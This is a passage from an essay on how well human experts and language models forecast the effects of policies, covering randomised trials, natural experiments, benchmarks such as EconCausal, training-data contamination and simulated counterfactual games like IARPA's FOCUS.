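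The full study collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people. Neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat simple benchmarks. Giving people tips on good forecasting, or more details about the programme or the place, did not detectably help. This gives reason to doubt that a strong forecasting record will carry over to the long-run effects of policies.

No one seems to have run a comparable test on language models yet. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) comes close, but it asks models to predict effects from public descriptions of planned studies, without early results to extrapolate from. A direct test would give a model the two-year results of a trial, ask for the ten-year effect, and compare its answer with the surrogate index and with simple rules, such as assuming that the early effect lasts or that it fades to nothing. The long-run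 results would have to be unpublished when the model answers, since published results may be in its training data. Few trials run that long, so a model's record on such questions would grow slowly.

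## Predicting the results of randomised policy trials

Randomised trials come closest to resolving counterfactual claims, because the untreated group provides an estimate of what would have happened to the treated group without the policy. Suppose 40 cities want a drinks tax and agree to pick 20 of them by lottery to have one. The estimated effect is the average obesity rate in the taxed cities minus the average in the untaxed ones, and anyone can forecast it before the results arrive.

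Such a trial can distinguish between the two advisers whose Berkeley forecasts scored the same, even though only one of them thought the tax worked. That adviser would predict that the trial will find a fall of about three percentage points, and the other would predict no fall. If the trial measured a fall of 0.5 points, their squared errors would be 6.25 and 0.25 respectively. Assigning the policy by lottery also rules out confounding.

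The measured effect is still only an estimate. If *f* is the forecast, *τ* the true effect and SE the standard error of the trial's estimate, then

expected squared error = (*f* − *τ*)² + SE²

Even someone who knew the true effect would expect a squared error of SE² when predicting a trial's estimate, where SE is the estimate's standard error. Researchers can subtract SE² from the forecasts' expected squared error to estimate how far the forecasts are from the true effects.

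### Ranking treatments and estimating their size

A forecaster can rank treatments correctly and still misjudge the size of their effects. Suppose a city is choosing between three reminder letters for people with unpaid fines, which would raise the payment rate by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points. One forecaster predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation between these forecasts and the results is 1, although every forecast is four times the true effect. A second forecaster predicts 2.5, 2 and 1.5. She ranks the letters in reverse order, so her correlation is −1, but her mean squared error is 1.5, compared with 42 for the first forecaster.

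The first forecaster is more useful if the city has to send one of the letters. But if a letter must raise payment by 5 points to cover its cost, the second is more useful, because their forecasts correctly imply that the city should send none of them. Most policy decisions need some of both skills, so a correlation alone doesn't fully measure accuracy.

Consistent exaggeration is easier to correct than a bad ranking. Someone who knew from earlier trials that the first forecaster's numbers run four times too high could divide them by four and get all three effects exactly right.

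### How well people predict trials

For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists DellaVigna and Pope tested 15 ways of motivating people to work at a task, some financial and some psychological. 208 academic experts forecast the results, as did PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts who were more senior, more often cited or from a more relevant field did no better than the rest.

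As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. DellaVigna and Pope also used measures of effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to identify "superforecasters" among the non-experts. These superforecasters beat the experts on forecasts that had not been used to select them.

The Social Science Prediction Platform provides a much wider test than one experiment on one task. Researchers post studies there and invite forecasts before they publish the results. The platform's surveys have covered cash payments in Chicago, non-compete agreements, and VAT exemptions on food in Papua New Guinea. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed its first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

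People overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in the relevant field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so choosing the most confident adviser may be a mistake for a minister. People who were accurate in one study tended to be accurate in others, which gives some support to judging forecasters by their record. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving consistently accurate forecasters more weight and shrinking everyone's forecasts.

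One likely reason for the optimism is that forecasters learn about effects from published studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States. Nudge units test light-touch changes, such as rewording a letter, to get more people to take some action. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' own trials.

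Anyone who predicted the units' results from the journals would therefore have overestimated them about sixfold. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials, because journals mostly print the trials that happened to find large effects. Differences in the kinds of nudge account for most of the rest. Little of the gap seems to arise because nudges weaken when governments use them on a large population.

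People who run such trials may have a better sense of the true size of the effects. An interview with Linos on the website of The Decision Lab, a behavioural-science firm, is titled *Nudges Work (and practitioners know exactly how well)*. That would make sense, since practitioners see the failures that journals leave out. There is much less evidence about ministers and other officials who choose between policies than about academics.

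Academics also don't reliably outperform simple models. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reached this conclusion after re-examining five forecasting studies, including the incentives experiment and the nudge trials. An AI model's record should also be compared with those of simple models, because beating a panel of professors is less impressive if a crude rule beats them too.

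### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues circulated an influential study testing how well OpenAI's GPT-4 could predict the results of survey experiments. *Nature* published a version in 2026, and Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes the study in a commentary. The researchers took 70 experiments from the United States, with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents and the experimental messages, and asked how those people would answer. They then compared the predicted effects with the real ones.

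GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results and often distinguished the more effective messages from the less effective ones, but the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Averaging GPT-4's forecasts with people's gave better accuracy than either alone, so the model and the people must have made partly different mistakes.

Other tests of that generation of models mostly concern ranking or direction. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76%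 of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, and distorted the effect sizes. An interaction means that an effect depends on something else, such as the participant's age, so a government needs to predict interactions when deciding whom to offer a programme to.

Field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, are closer to policy than surveys are. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built an automated system that predicted the outcomes of 276 such experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. It performed poorly on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 78% figure doesn't measure how far off the effect sizes were. The experiments also came from well-known published work, which a language model may well have been trained on.

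The strongest evidence on predicting the size of effects is in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), by the economist Eva Vivalt, who also helps to run the prediction platform. She gave models the public plans that researchers register before running a study and asked them to predict the effect on each outcome. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. Nearly all the papers report randomised experiments. The table shows the mean squared error, in squared standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, on the 862 questions from 21 papers released in May 2026 or later.

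| Forecast | Training data reportedly ends | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.035 |
| Zero for everything | – | 0.040 |

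GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39% below that of the better benchmark. Part of the remaining error was noise in the trials. On the questions where Vivalt could correct for this noise by subtracting the squared standard error, Astra's squared error fell to 0.0145 and the benchmark's to 0.0323, making Astra's 55% lower.

Newer models also seem to exaggerate effects less. GPT-4's predicted effects were twice the real ones. When Vivalt plotted measured effects against forecasts for the three newest models, the slopes were between 0.86 and 0.90, so a forecast 0.10 SD higher corresponded to a measured effect nearly 0.09 SD higher. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods and covered different kinds of experiment.

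The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and wider ranges tended to have larger errors. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, with ranges that contained the result only 65.3% of the time. Human forecasters on the platform did worse than the models, as their more confident forecasts tended to be less accurate.

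Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, which is large compared with many policy effects. In the nudge units' figures, about 17.5% of people took the desired action without a nudge, so a typical nudge's effect of 1.4 percentage points is roughly 0.04 SD, smaller than Astra's median error. The same error might not matter at all for a large cash grant or a training scheme.

The number of questions also overstates the amount of evidence. Many of the 862 questions are about different outcomes or subgroups in the same trial, so the sample is closer to 21 observations than to 862. A few badly forecast papers account for much of the error. Vivalt compares the models with simple benchmarks rather than with people forecasting the same trials, so the study doesn't show how they compare with a good panel of economists.

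### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had the model answer as if it were each participant, while Vivalt asked for the effect directly. With the first approach, researchers may be tempted to trust the simulated effects after checking only that simulated people answer like real people.

Li and Ji (2026) tested this shortcut in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 interventions. They simulated every participant with three small language models. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the 23 to 24 points for two conventional regression methods. Their predictions of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions.

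Trying to make the answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji used the control group to choose among prompts, as a researcher without trial results would have to. The prompt that made individual answers most accurate worsened the estimated effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

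As with conditional forecasts, policy depends on the difference between two predictions, here the responses of a simulated person who saw the message and one who didn't. A model can describe both plausibly and still get the difference wrong. The errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in the answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the simulation overstated how much people act on their beliefs.

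All three models were small and well behind the frontier in 2026, so these error sizes probably don't describe the best current systems. The warning about validation applies more widely. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on individual responses from 210 experiments and brought its answers 26% closer to the distribution of human answers in studies it had not seen. The training made the answers more realistic, but given Li and Ji's results, we shouldn't assume that the estimated effects improved as well.

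### When the model may have read the result

People forecasting an unpublished trial usually haven't seen its results, but a language model's training data may include the paper, its abstract, a conference talk or a news report. Researchers call this *contamination*. A contaminated model can appear to judge cause and effect very well when it is only recalling results, which won't help it predict the effects of a new policy.

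Contamination can also bias a trial's own estimate. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a model's predictions of participants' outcomes to make the estimated effect more precise. The estimate stays unbiased only if the predictions are unrelated to who received the treatment, and a model that had seen the outcomes could violate that condition.

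The basic safeguard is to use results that appeared after the model's training data ended. Checking the publication date isn't enough, because economists often present their findings months or years before they release a paper. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, CVs and the press, and excluded any paper with one. The models had no web access, and she prompted them to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the final sample but did flag some from papers she had excluded, so the prompt does catch some contamination. A result in the training data could still influence a forecast without the model flagging it.

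Vivalt then removed the papers that each model had forecast best, reasoning that those were the most likely to have leaked into its training data. Each model still beat the benchmark with about half the papers removed. According to the training dates in the table, Claude Opus 4.6's data ended at least eight months before any of these papers appeared, yet it did about as well as models whose data ended in December or January. If leaks explained most of the accuracy, the later models should have had a clear advantage. GPT-5.1 had the oldest data and the worst score, but it is also the least capable of the six, so its score is weak evidence either way.

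I find this fairly convincing evidence that recent models can predict the results of trials they haven't read about. However, companies report their own training dates, and researchers may have revised their registered plans after seeing early results. Some plans also included findings from a pilot study, although dropping those papers made little difference.

A training cutoff also can't correct for which trials get written up. Models learn from a literature in which published nudge trials show effects six times as large as those in the nudge units' own trials. If the test also uses only published trials, a model that has learned this exaggeration will score well. Registered plans help because they are written before anyone knows the results, but Vivalt could only score trials whose results had been released. She started with 14,103 possible questions and dropped about nine in ten, mostly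 because the papers didn't report a matching number. Trials with detailed plans and clearly reported outcomes may be easier to predict than the rest.

### From a trial to a national policy

Even if a model predicted every trial correctly, a government would still have to judge whether a trial's effect would appear in other places, and forecasters have been poor at that. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) asked experts how much the results of an experiment would change with different participants, a different task or a different measure of output. The results hardly varied across demographic groups and were much more stable than the experts had expected. Assuming that nothing would change predicted the outcome very well, and the experts' forecasts added little.

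That assumption is probably safer for a work task than for a social programme. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that field experiments outside Western countries seem to be harder for language models to predict. Li and Ji likewise found that errors in their models' estimated effects varied much more between countries than errors in individual answers.

Scale can change an effect even if the place stays the same. Imagine a trial that trains 1,000 of a country's 100,000 jobseekers and raises their employment rate by 6 percentage points. If half of those extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers, the country gains only 3 jobs for every 100 people trained. The trial would miss nearly all the losses because it compares trainees with a small control group, and most of the jobseekers who lose out are in neither group. A forecaster who predicted 6 points would get a perfect score,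 but a minister who relied on that forecast would expect twice the actual gain in employment.

Scale can also make a policy more effective. A tax on sugary drinks in 20 cities gives manufacturers little reason to change their recipes, and residents can shop in the next town. A national tax might lead companies to cut the sugar in all their drinks, and would be much harder to avoid by shopping elsewhere. Whether scale helps or hurts, the trial's effect and the national effect are different quantities, and only forecasts of the trial's effect can be checked against its results.

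Political responses also differ between a trial and a national policy. Cities that sign up for a trial presumably intend to keep the tax until the trial ends. A national government would face lobbying from drinks companies and perhaps an election fought over the tax, and might repeal it before it could affect people's weight. Most trials also end long before the outcomes that matter for policy occur, so their results share the problems of early indicators.

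Many of the largest policies never get a randomised trial. No central bank will set interest rates at random, and a country can't randomly assign half its citizens to a different constitution. A forecaster's record on trials therefore comes mostly from policies that can be given to some people and withheld from others, such as letters, grants and training courses. One question in Vivalt's study is how a pricing scheme would affect the share of a shop's visitors who buy something. Skill at such questions may carry over to national tax policy, but the trials can't confirm this.

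Two of the studies that Vivalt collected weren't randomised. One examines bans on phones in schools, and the other restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Their researchers had to compare places that changed their rules with places that didn't, as in the studies of Philadelphia and Berkeley. A model's forecast can still be scored against the resulting estimate, but a large error might mean the estimate was wrong.

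## Predicting the results of natural experiments

A *natural experiment* occurs when a real event exposes some places to a policy and not others in a way close to chance, which lets researchers estimate the policy's effect. Researchers can study policies this way that no trial could test, including minimum wages and gun laws, and forecasters can try to predict the estimates before they are published.

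### Two ways to estimate an effect without a lottery

Suppose 100 cities vote on a drinks tax and some adopt it. *Difference-in-differences* compares how much the outcome changes in the two groups. With invented numbers, the obesity rate rises from 20% to 22% over five years in the cities with the tax, and from 24% to 27% in the others:

Effect = (22 − 20) − (27 − 24) = −1 percentage point

Comparing changes removes the effect of permanent differences between the groups, such as the taxed cities having leaner residents. The method assumes that without the tax, obesity would have risen by three points in both groups. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. If the taxed cities were also building more cycle lanes, the estimate of the tax's effect would include any weight that people lost by cycling.

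*Regression discontinuity* compares places just above and just below a threshold. If a city adopts the tax when more than half of its voters approve, cities with 51% and 49% approval should be alike in almost everything except the tax. If obesity five years later is 23% just above the threshold and 24.5% just below it, the estimated effect is −1.5 percentage points. This method doesn't require parallel trends, but it uses only a few of the cities and measures the effect only where voters were almost evenly split.

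A forecast can be scored against either estimate. A forecast of −2 would have a squared error of 1 against the first and 0.25 against the second.

### Errors in the answer key

As with trials, chance errors in the estimates limit even a perfect forecaster's score. Suppose true effects vary from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. The share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between policies is called their *reliability*:

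Reliability = 2² / (2² + 2²) = 0.5

Even a perfect forecaster can expect a correlation of at most about 0.71 with the estimates, which is the square root of the estimates' reliability. If a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the estimates, their correlation with the true effects would be about 0.5/0.71, or 0.71.

Predicting only the direction of an effect doesn't avoid the problem. If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, a quarter of the estimates will have the wrong sign, so a perfect forecaster would score only 75%.

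Counting only statistically significant estimates removes most sign errors but exaggerates the effects. In this example, an estimate is significant if it is more than 3.9 points from zero, which happens about one time in six. About 96% of these estimates have the right sign. Their average size is 5.2 points, but the true effects behind them average 2.6. If journals published only significant results, someone who correctly predicted every true effect would seem to underestimate the effects by half.

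These calculations cover only chance errors. A poor comparison group adds an error that the standard error leaves out and that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. *Impact of soda tax on beverage price, sale, purchase, and consumption*, a review of natural experiments, lists several estimates for Philadelphia's tax. One study found that sales of taxed drinks fell by 8.3% relative to the surrounding metropolitan area, while others found falls of 38.9% to 50% relative to Baltimore. The studies may also differ in their data. A forecast of a 10% fall would be more accurate than a forecast of 45% if scored against the first estimate, but less accurate if scored against the others.

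The effect of a drinks tax on prices is easier to agree on. *Philadelphia Beverage Tax and Association With Prices, Purchasing, and Individual-Level Substitution* found that the price of taxed drinks in one pharmacy chain rose by 1.6 cents an ounce relative to Baltimore (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.0), and that comparing Philadelphia with Providence gave similar results. The results available for checking forecasts are therefore most reliable for shop prices, the least informative step in the tax's chain of effects.

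The answer can also depend on whom the researchers study. *City-Level Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes and Youth Body Mass Index Percentile* (Young, Hedderson and colleagues, 2024) found that BMI percentile fell significantly among 44,771 young people in four taxed Californian cities, relative to those in untaxed cities. Liu and colleagues found no significant change among adults overall, but they did find modest falls among women and among adults under 40. If organisers asked only whether the Californian taxes reduced BMI, they could mark the same forecast right or wrong, depending on which result they chose.

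### Predicting the direction of published effects

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of language models on findings of this kind. It contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers, most of them based on natural experiments or similar methods and some on randomised trials. For each finding, the model reads a description of the setting, such as a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession. It then predicts whether the study reported a significant increase in the outcome, a significant decrease, no significant effect or mixed results.

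The best models were right about 84% of the time in economics and 83% in finance. But when the study had found no significant effect, the 19 models' average accuracy across the benchmark's tasks was 19%, worse than the 25% expected from picking one of the four answers at random. The models nearly always predicted that a policy would have an effect, a bias that would make their policy advice less reliable.

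Part of the problem is the answer key, since a study may find no significant effect because it was too small to detect one. In the example above, five in six estimates would be labelled "no significant effect" even though the true effects were rarely close to zero. Language models also extracted and filtered the findings, and they may have made mistakes. Three economists checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the findings that had passed the filter, using criteria that covered more than the sign of the effect.

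Policymakers often have to rely on evidence gathered elsewhere. In a second task, Lee and colleagues told the models what one study had found and asked them to predict the result of a related study in a different setting. For example, they might tell a model that larger subsidies increased insurance take-up in a field experiment in China, and ask it to predict their effect on an American insurance exchange.

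The models averaged 74.75% on 415 such pairs. Copying the first study's answer would have scored 70.12%. On the 124 pairs where the two studies disagreed, the models averaged 44.27%, compared with 55.81% when they didn't see the first study. Seeing a related finding therefore lowered their score by more than 11 points when the studies disagreed and raised it by about 4 when they agreed. An unrelated finding lowered the score by about 4 points in both cases, so the extra text can't explain the whole drop.

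Copying is reasonable if effects usually carry over, but it fails when a policymaker most needs a warning. The problem varied by model, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 80.6% on the pairs that disagreed. Three economists who each answered ten questions scored 47% on such pairs, compared with 36% for the commercial models on the same questions, but this sample is too small to rank people against models.

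Contamination probably isn't the main reason for the scores. The models averaged 72% on 101 pairs whose second paper appeared after August 2025, only slightly below their score on the main set. However, the two sets of papers differ in other ways.

### Whether the models lean towards government intervention

Errors about policy matter more if they favour one political side. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a bias with 1,056 of the same findings, on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, the first group might expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, and the second might expect it to reduce hiring. Four language models classified what each side would expect without seeing the results, and two economists accepted more than 90% of the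 classifications they reviewed.

Of 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the study's result matched the pro-intervention expectation. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly more accurate when it matched the pro-market expectation. Commercial models averaged 72.5% accuracy on pro-intervention results and 64.1% on pro-market results, while open-weight models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. The gap was largest on healthcare, at 20 percentage points, and was only one point on trade.

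Harder questions on the pro-market side don't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers matched questions by topic and estimated difficulty, the average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

But a model with no political preference could produce a similar gap. Among the 878 findings that matched one of the two expectations, 57.7% matched the pro-intervention one. A model that could reliably answer 36% of these questions and guessed the rest, choosing the pro-intervention answer 57.7% of the time, would score about 73% when that answer is right and 63% when the pro-market answer is right. These scores are close to the commercial models' results.

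Such a model would make as many pro-intervention errors as pro-market errors. The commercial models came close, with an excess of pro-intervention errors equal to only 2.3% of all their errors. The excess was 7.3% for the open models, which is harder to explain in this way.

Guessing from past results is sensible if the published record is representative. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, because researchers and journals choose which questions to study and which results to publish. If journals favour findings that support intervention, the benchmark would reward a model for repeating their bias. Either way, someone using these models should expect more mistakes when the correct result is pro-market.

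### Forty well-known policies

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026) asked models directly what would have happened without a policy. The test uses 40 cases, including New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage rise and Israel's class-size rule. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, and 79.6% of the 8,000 answers were correct.

That average combines two kinds of question with very different results. On 14 yes/no questions, such as whether the minimum-wage rise reduced employment, the models were right 98.7% of the time. But the correct answer to all 14 was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

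The other 26 questions asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. Accuracy on these questions was 69.3% but depended heavily on the prompt. It reached 94% when the prompt asked for causes and confounders before the answer, and fell to 34.2% when the prompt suggested that the policy had made no difference. "No significant change" was never the right answer, so the test could not measure whether a model can recognise an ineffective policy.

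The paper's main conclusion is that models struggle with counter-intuitive findings. In one such case, a daycare centre began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. On the directional questions, however, the models scored 68.2% on obvious cases and 69.0% on counter-intuitive ones.

The evidence for the conclusion comes from prompts that asked the models to reason step by step. These prompts raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious cases but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. With these prompts, the models reached 83.8% on the counter-intuitive cases, and the paper's averages imply about 97% on the rest. Surprising findings may therefore remain harder to predict even after the model has reasoned about them.

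This comparison relies on only eight counter-intuitive cases, and two of them lowered the average considerably. Averaged over all prompts, the models scored 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on laws that let people carry concealed handguns. They averaged about 79% on the other six, higher than on the obvious cases.

The wording of the questions could also explain some errors. To indicate that the handgun laws increased violent crime, a model has to answer "decrease", because the question is about what would have happened without them. When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease", which is the answer a model would give if it failed to reverse the sign. He interprets these errors as intuition overriding knowledge, but the test can't separate the two explanations.

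The labels are uncertain as well. He alone decided which findings were counter-intuitive, then asked three people to predict the results. They were right 63% to 65% of the time. Their agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they evidently didn't share an intuition that the findings could contradict. Researchers also still disagree about some of the answers, such as those on the handgun laws.

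The 8,000 answers provide an amount of evidence closer to that of 40 observations, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%. The cases were also prominent enough that the models had probably read about them. The study is therefore useful for finding out how prompts affect a model's use of familiar evidence, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could judge a new policy.

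### Using a forecast as the comparison group

When a national policy leaves no unaffected places to compare, researchers can forecast what would have happened without it and subtract the forecast from what did happen. *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children* does this for the UK's levy on sugary drinks, which the government announced in March 2016 and introduced in April 2018. The researchers projected child obesity from the trend before the announcement, because drinks companies might have changed their recipes before the levy began. They then compared the projection with measurements from November 2019 and found that obesity among girls aged 10 to 11 was lower than projected.

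Forecasting accuracy might seem to be what matters here, but Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, show that for an average effect it is more important that the errors cancel out. If the method covers many places, then

estimated average effect = true average effect + average of (Y(0) − forecast)

where Y(0) is the outcome without the policy. Suppose 400 cities adopt a tax that does nothing. One forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points but are as likely to be too high as too low. If they are independent, the estimated effect will typically be off by 4/√400 = 0.2 points. A second forecaster is exactly one point too high in every city. The second has a mean squared error of 1, against 16 for the first, but makes the useless tax appear to cut obesity by a full point.

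Someone using an accuracy score would therefore pick the wrong forecaster for this job. The relevant test is whether the forecasts are right on average, which statisticians call *unbiasedness*.

Very simple forecasts can pass. Botosaru and colleagues prove that if an outcome has no steady trend, any weighted average of its past values is an unbiased forecast, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and add up to one. Last year's value alone is therefore enough. But if obesity is rising by a point a year, last year's value is a point too low everywhere, and a useless tax would appear to raise obesity. Doubling last year's value and subtracting the value from the year before removes this bias. If obesity was 20% and then 21%, for example, the forecast is 2 × 21 − 20 = 22%. However, if each year's figure contains independent random error, that error adds five times as much variance to this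 forecast as it does when last year's value is used alone.

Choosing between these forecasts by past accuracy can lead researchers back to the biased one. The paper instead recommends reporting results for several assumptions about the trend. They can also run a placebo check, in which they pretend the policy began a few years earlier and see whether the method finds an effect where there was none.

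No check on past data protects against a new shock that affects every place, such as a pandemic. The errors are then all in the same direction, so adding more cities doesn't help. Difference-in-differences handles this better because the shock also affects the comparison group.

Researchers can also score AI models on baseline forecasts. A model could forecast obesity in hundreds of cities assuming no tax, and researchers could use the cities that never adopt one to check whether its forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The model might still make different errors in cities that do adopt the tax.

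The organisers of a 2023 competition at ACIC, a conference on causal inference, wanted to study the trade-off between forecasting well and estimating effects well. They asked entrants to predict simulated outcomes under six possible treatments, including the five that did not occur. They planned to release the results that May but do not appear to have published any.

### Registering forecasts before the study

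A cleaner test of causal judgement would use recent policies whose effects nobody has yet estimated. Researchers would first publish their analysis plan, including the outcome, the dates and the comparison group, and promise to report the result whatever it was. Models and human experts would then submit forecasts of the effect by the same deadline. Ideally both steps would happen before the outcome data existed, because researchers could otherwise often look at public data before writing their plan.

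To address the weaknesses of the existing benchmarks, organisers should require forecasts to give the size of the effect and a range around it, so that a model that predicts every policy will work loses points on the failures. They should also include policies favoured by each political side and report the results for each side separately.

A few dozen studies could be enough for this test. If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 and estimates have a standard error of 2, as assumed earlier, a perfect forecaster's lead over someone who always predicts the average effect would reach twice its standard error after about 24 independent studies. A forecaster who could explain half of the variation in true effects would need about 56. Vivalt collected only two non-randomised studies, which is far too few.

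A model could still do well by anticipating how economists usually choose their comparisons, including their usual mistakes. To detect this, researchers could register several comparison groups and ask for a forecast of each result. For Philadelphia's tax, forecasters would have made separate predictions for the comparisons with Baltimore and with the surrounding area. They would also give their own estimate of the true effect and explain why each comparison should overstate or understate it. Researchers could score the predicted gap between the two comparisons' results, but not the forecasters' estimates of the true effect.

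## Simulated worlds where the counterfactual can be scored

Researchers can score an estimate of a true effect in a world they can run twice, such as a computer game. They save the game, change one thing in a copy, and let both versions play on. The unchanged version shows Y(0), the outcome without the change, which nobody can observe for Berkeley. The same forecaster can also answer ordinary questions about the unchanged game, so researchers can check whether people or models that are good at ordinary forecasts are also good at predicting effects.

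### Running history twice

Suppose researchers copy a game at turn 60 and add 500 gold to one country's treasury in the copy. By turn 120 that country has 14 cities in the copy and 12 in the original, so the gold appears to have added two. One forecaster predicted 15 cities in the copy and 11 in the original. Each prediction was off by only one, but her predicted effect of four cities was twice the measured effect. Another forecaster predicted 20 and 18, which were both six too high, but got the effect exactly right.

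Games like this use random numbers to decide battles and some of the computer players' choices. Starting both versions from the same random seed doesn't give them the same luck for long, because a country that spends its gold on soldiers fights extra battles, which use up random numbers that would have decided something else. A single pair of runs therefore measures the effect plus a difference in luck. If luck makes the number of cities vary with a standard deviation of 3, the estimate from one pair has a standard error of about 4.2 cities, more than twice the effect in the example. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the standard error to about 0.4.

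### IARPA's experiment with human forecasters

Intelligence agencies draw lessons from their failures by judging what would have happened if analysts had worked differently. Little research had measured whether such judgements were accurate, according to *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, an archived IARPA programme page from 2020. IARPA, which funded the 2011 forecasting tournament, later ran a programme to measure this by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

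Quartz's 2020 article *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* is the fullest public account of the first round. One of the four competing teams consisted of 30 superforecasters, who answered 100 questions over a year about four simulations: the strategy game Civilization V, a chess variant, a model of species spreading, and a pandemic called PurplePox.

In the Civilization questions, computer players competed against each other and the forecasters read a report on the whole game. One 57-page report described how the Incas came to dominate the world by turn 500. The forecasters were then asked whether the Incas would still have become the leading power if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. This resembles a review of a past policy, because the forecasters knew what had happened and could use it as evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

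The rules put the superforecasters in roughly the position of a real analyst. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that they could not use machine learning or run altered games themselves. They had data from 50 unaltered games with six civilisations each, which gave them 300 histories from which to work out how often different outcomes occurred.

The superforecasters came first, 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. They won three of the five Civilization rounds and every round of the other simulations. Researchers had selected them for accuracy on real geopolitical questions, so their result is some evidence that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to counterfactuals.

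However, the superforecasters differed from the students in more than their forecasting record, and much of their advantage could have come from general ability and a good process. Another team, from the research firm Raytheon BBN, recruited members of the public through advertisements in Dayton, Ohio, without choosing them for a forecasting record. It screened them with intelligence and personality tests and had them alternate between individual work and group discussion. They finished 0.37 standard deviations above the control group, about 60% of the superforecasters' lead.

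Knowledge of the subject was a poor guide to accuracy. Epidemiologists who volunteered to advise the superforecasters on PurplePox also made their own predictions, which the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked on the project, called "way off". Tetlock said some people who knew Civilization V very well made poor forecasts, and others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules.

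Quartz reported that nobody had yet published research on the results, and no one seems to have done so since. The evidence from FOCUS is therefore a set of team scores in a news article, without margins of error. Don Moore, a psychologist who had worked on the Good Judgment Project but not on FOCUS, doubted that the superforecasters' lessons would generalise. His research suggested that people who overcome overconfidence in one domain may still be overconfident in another.

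### A first test on language models

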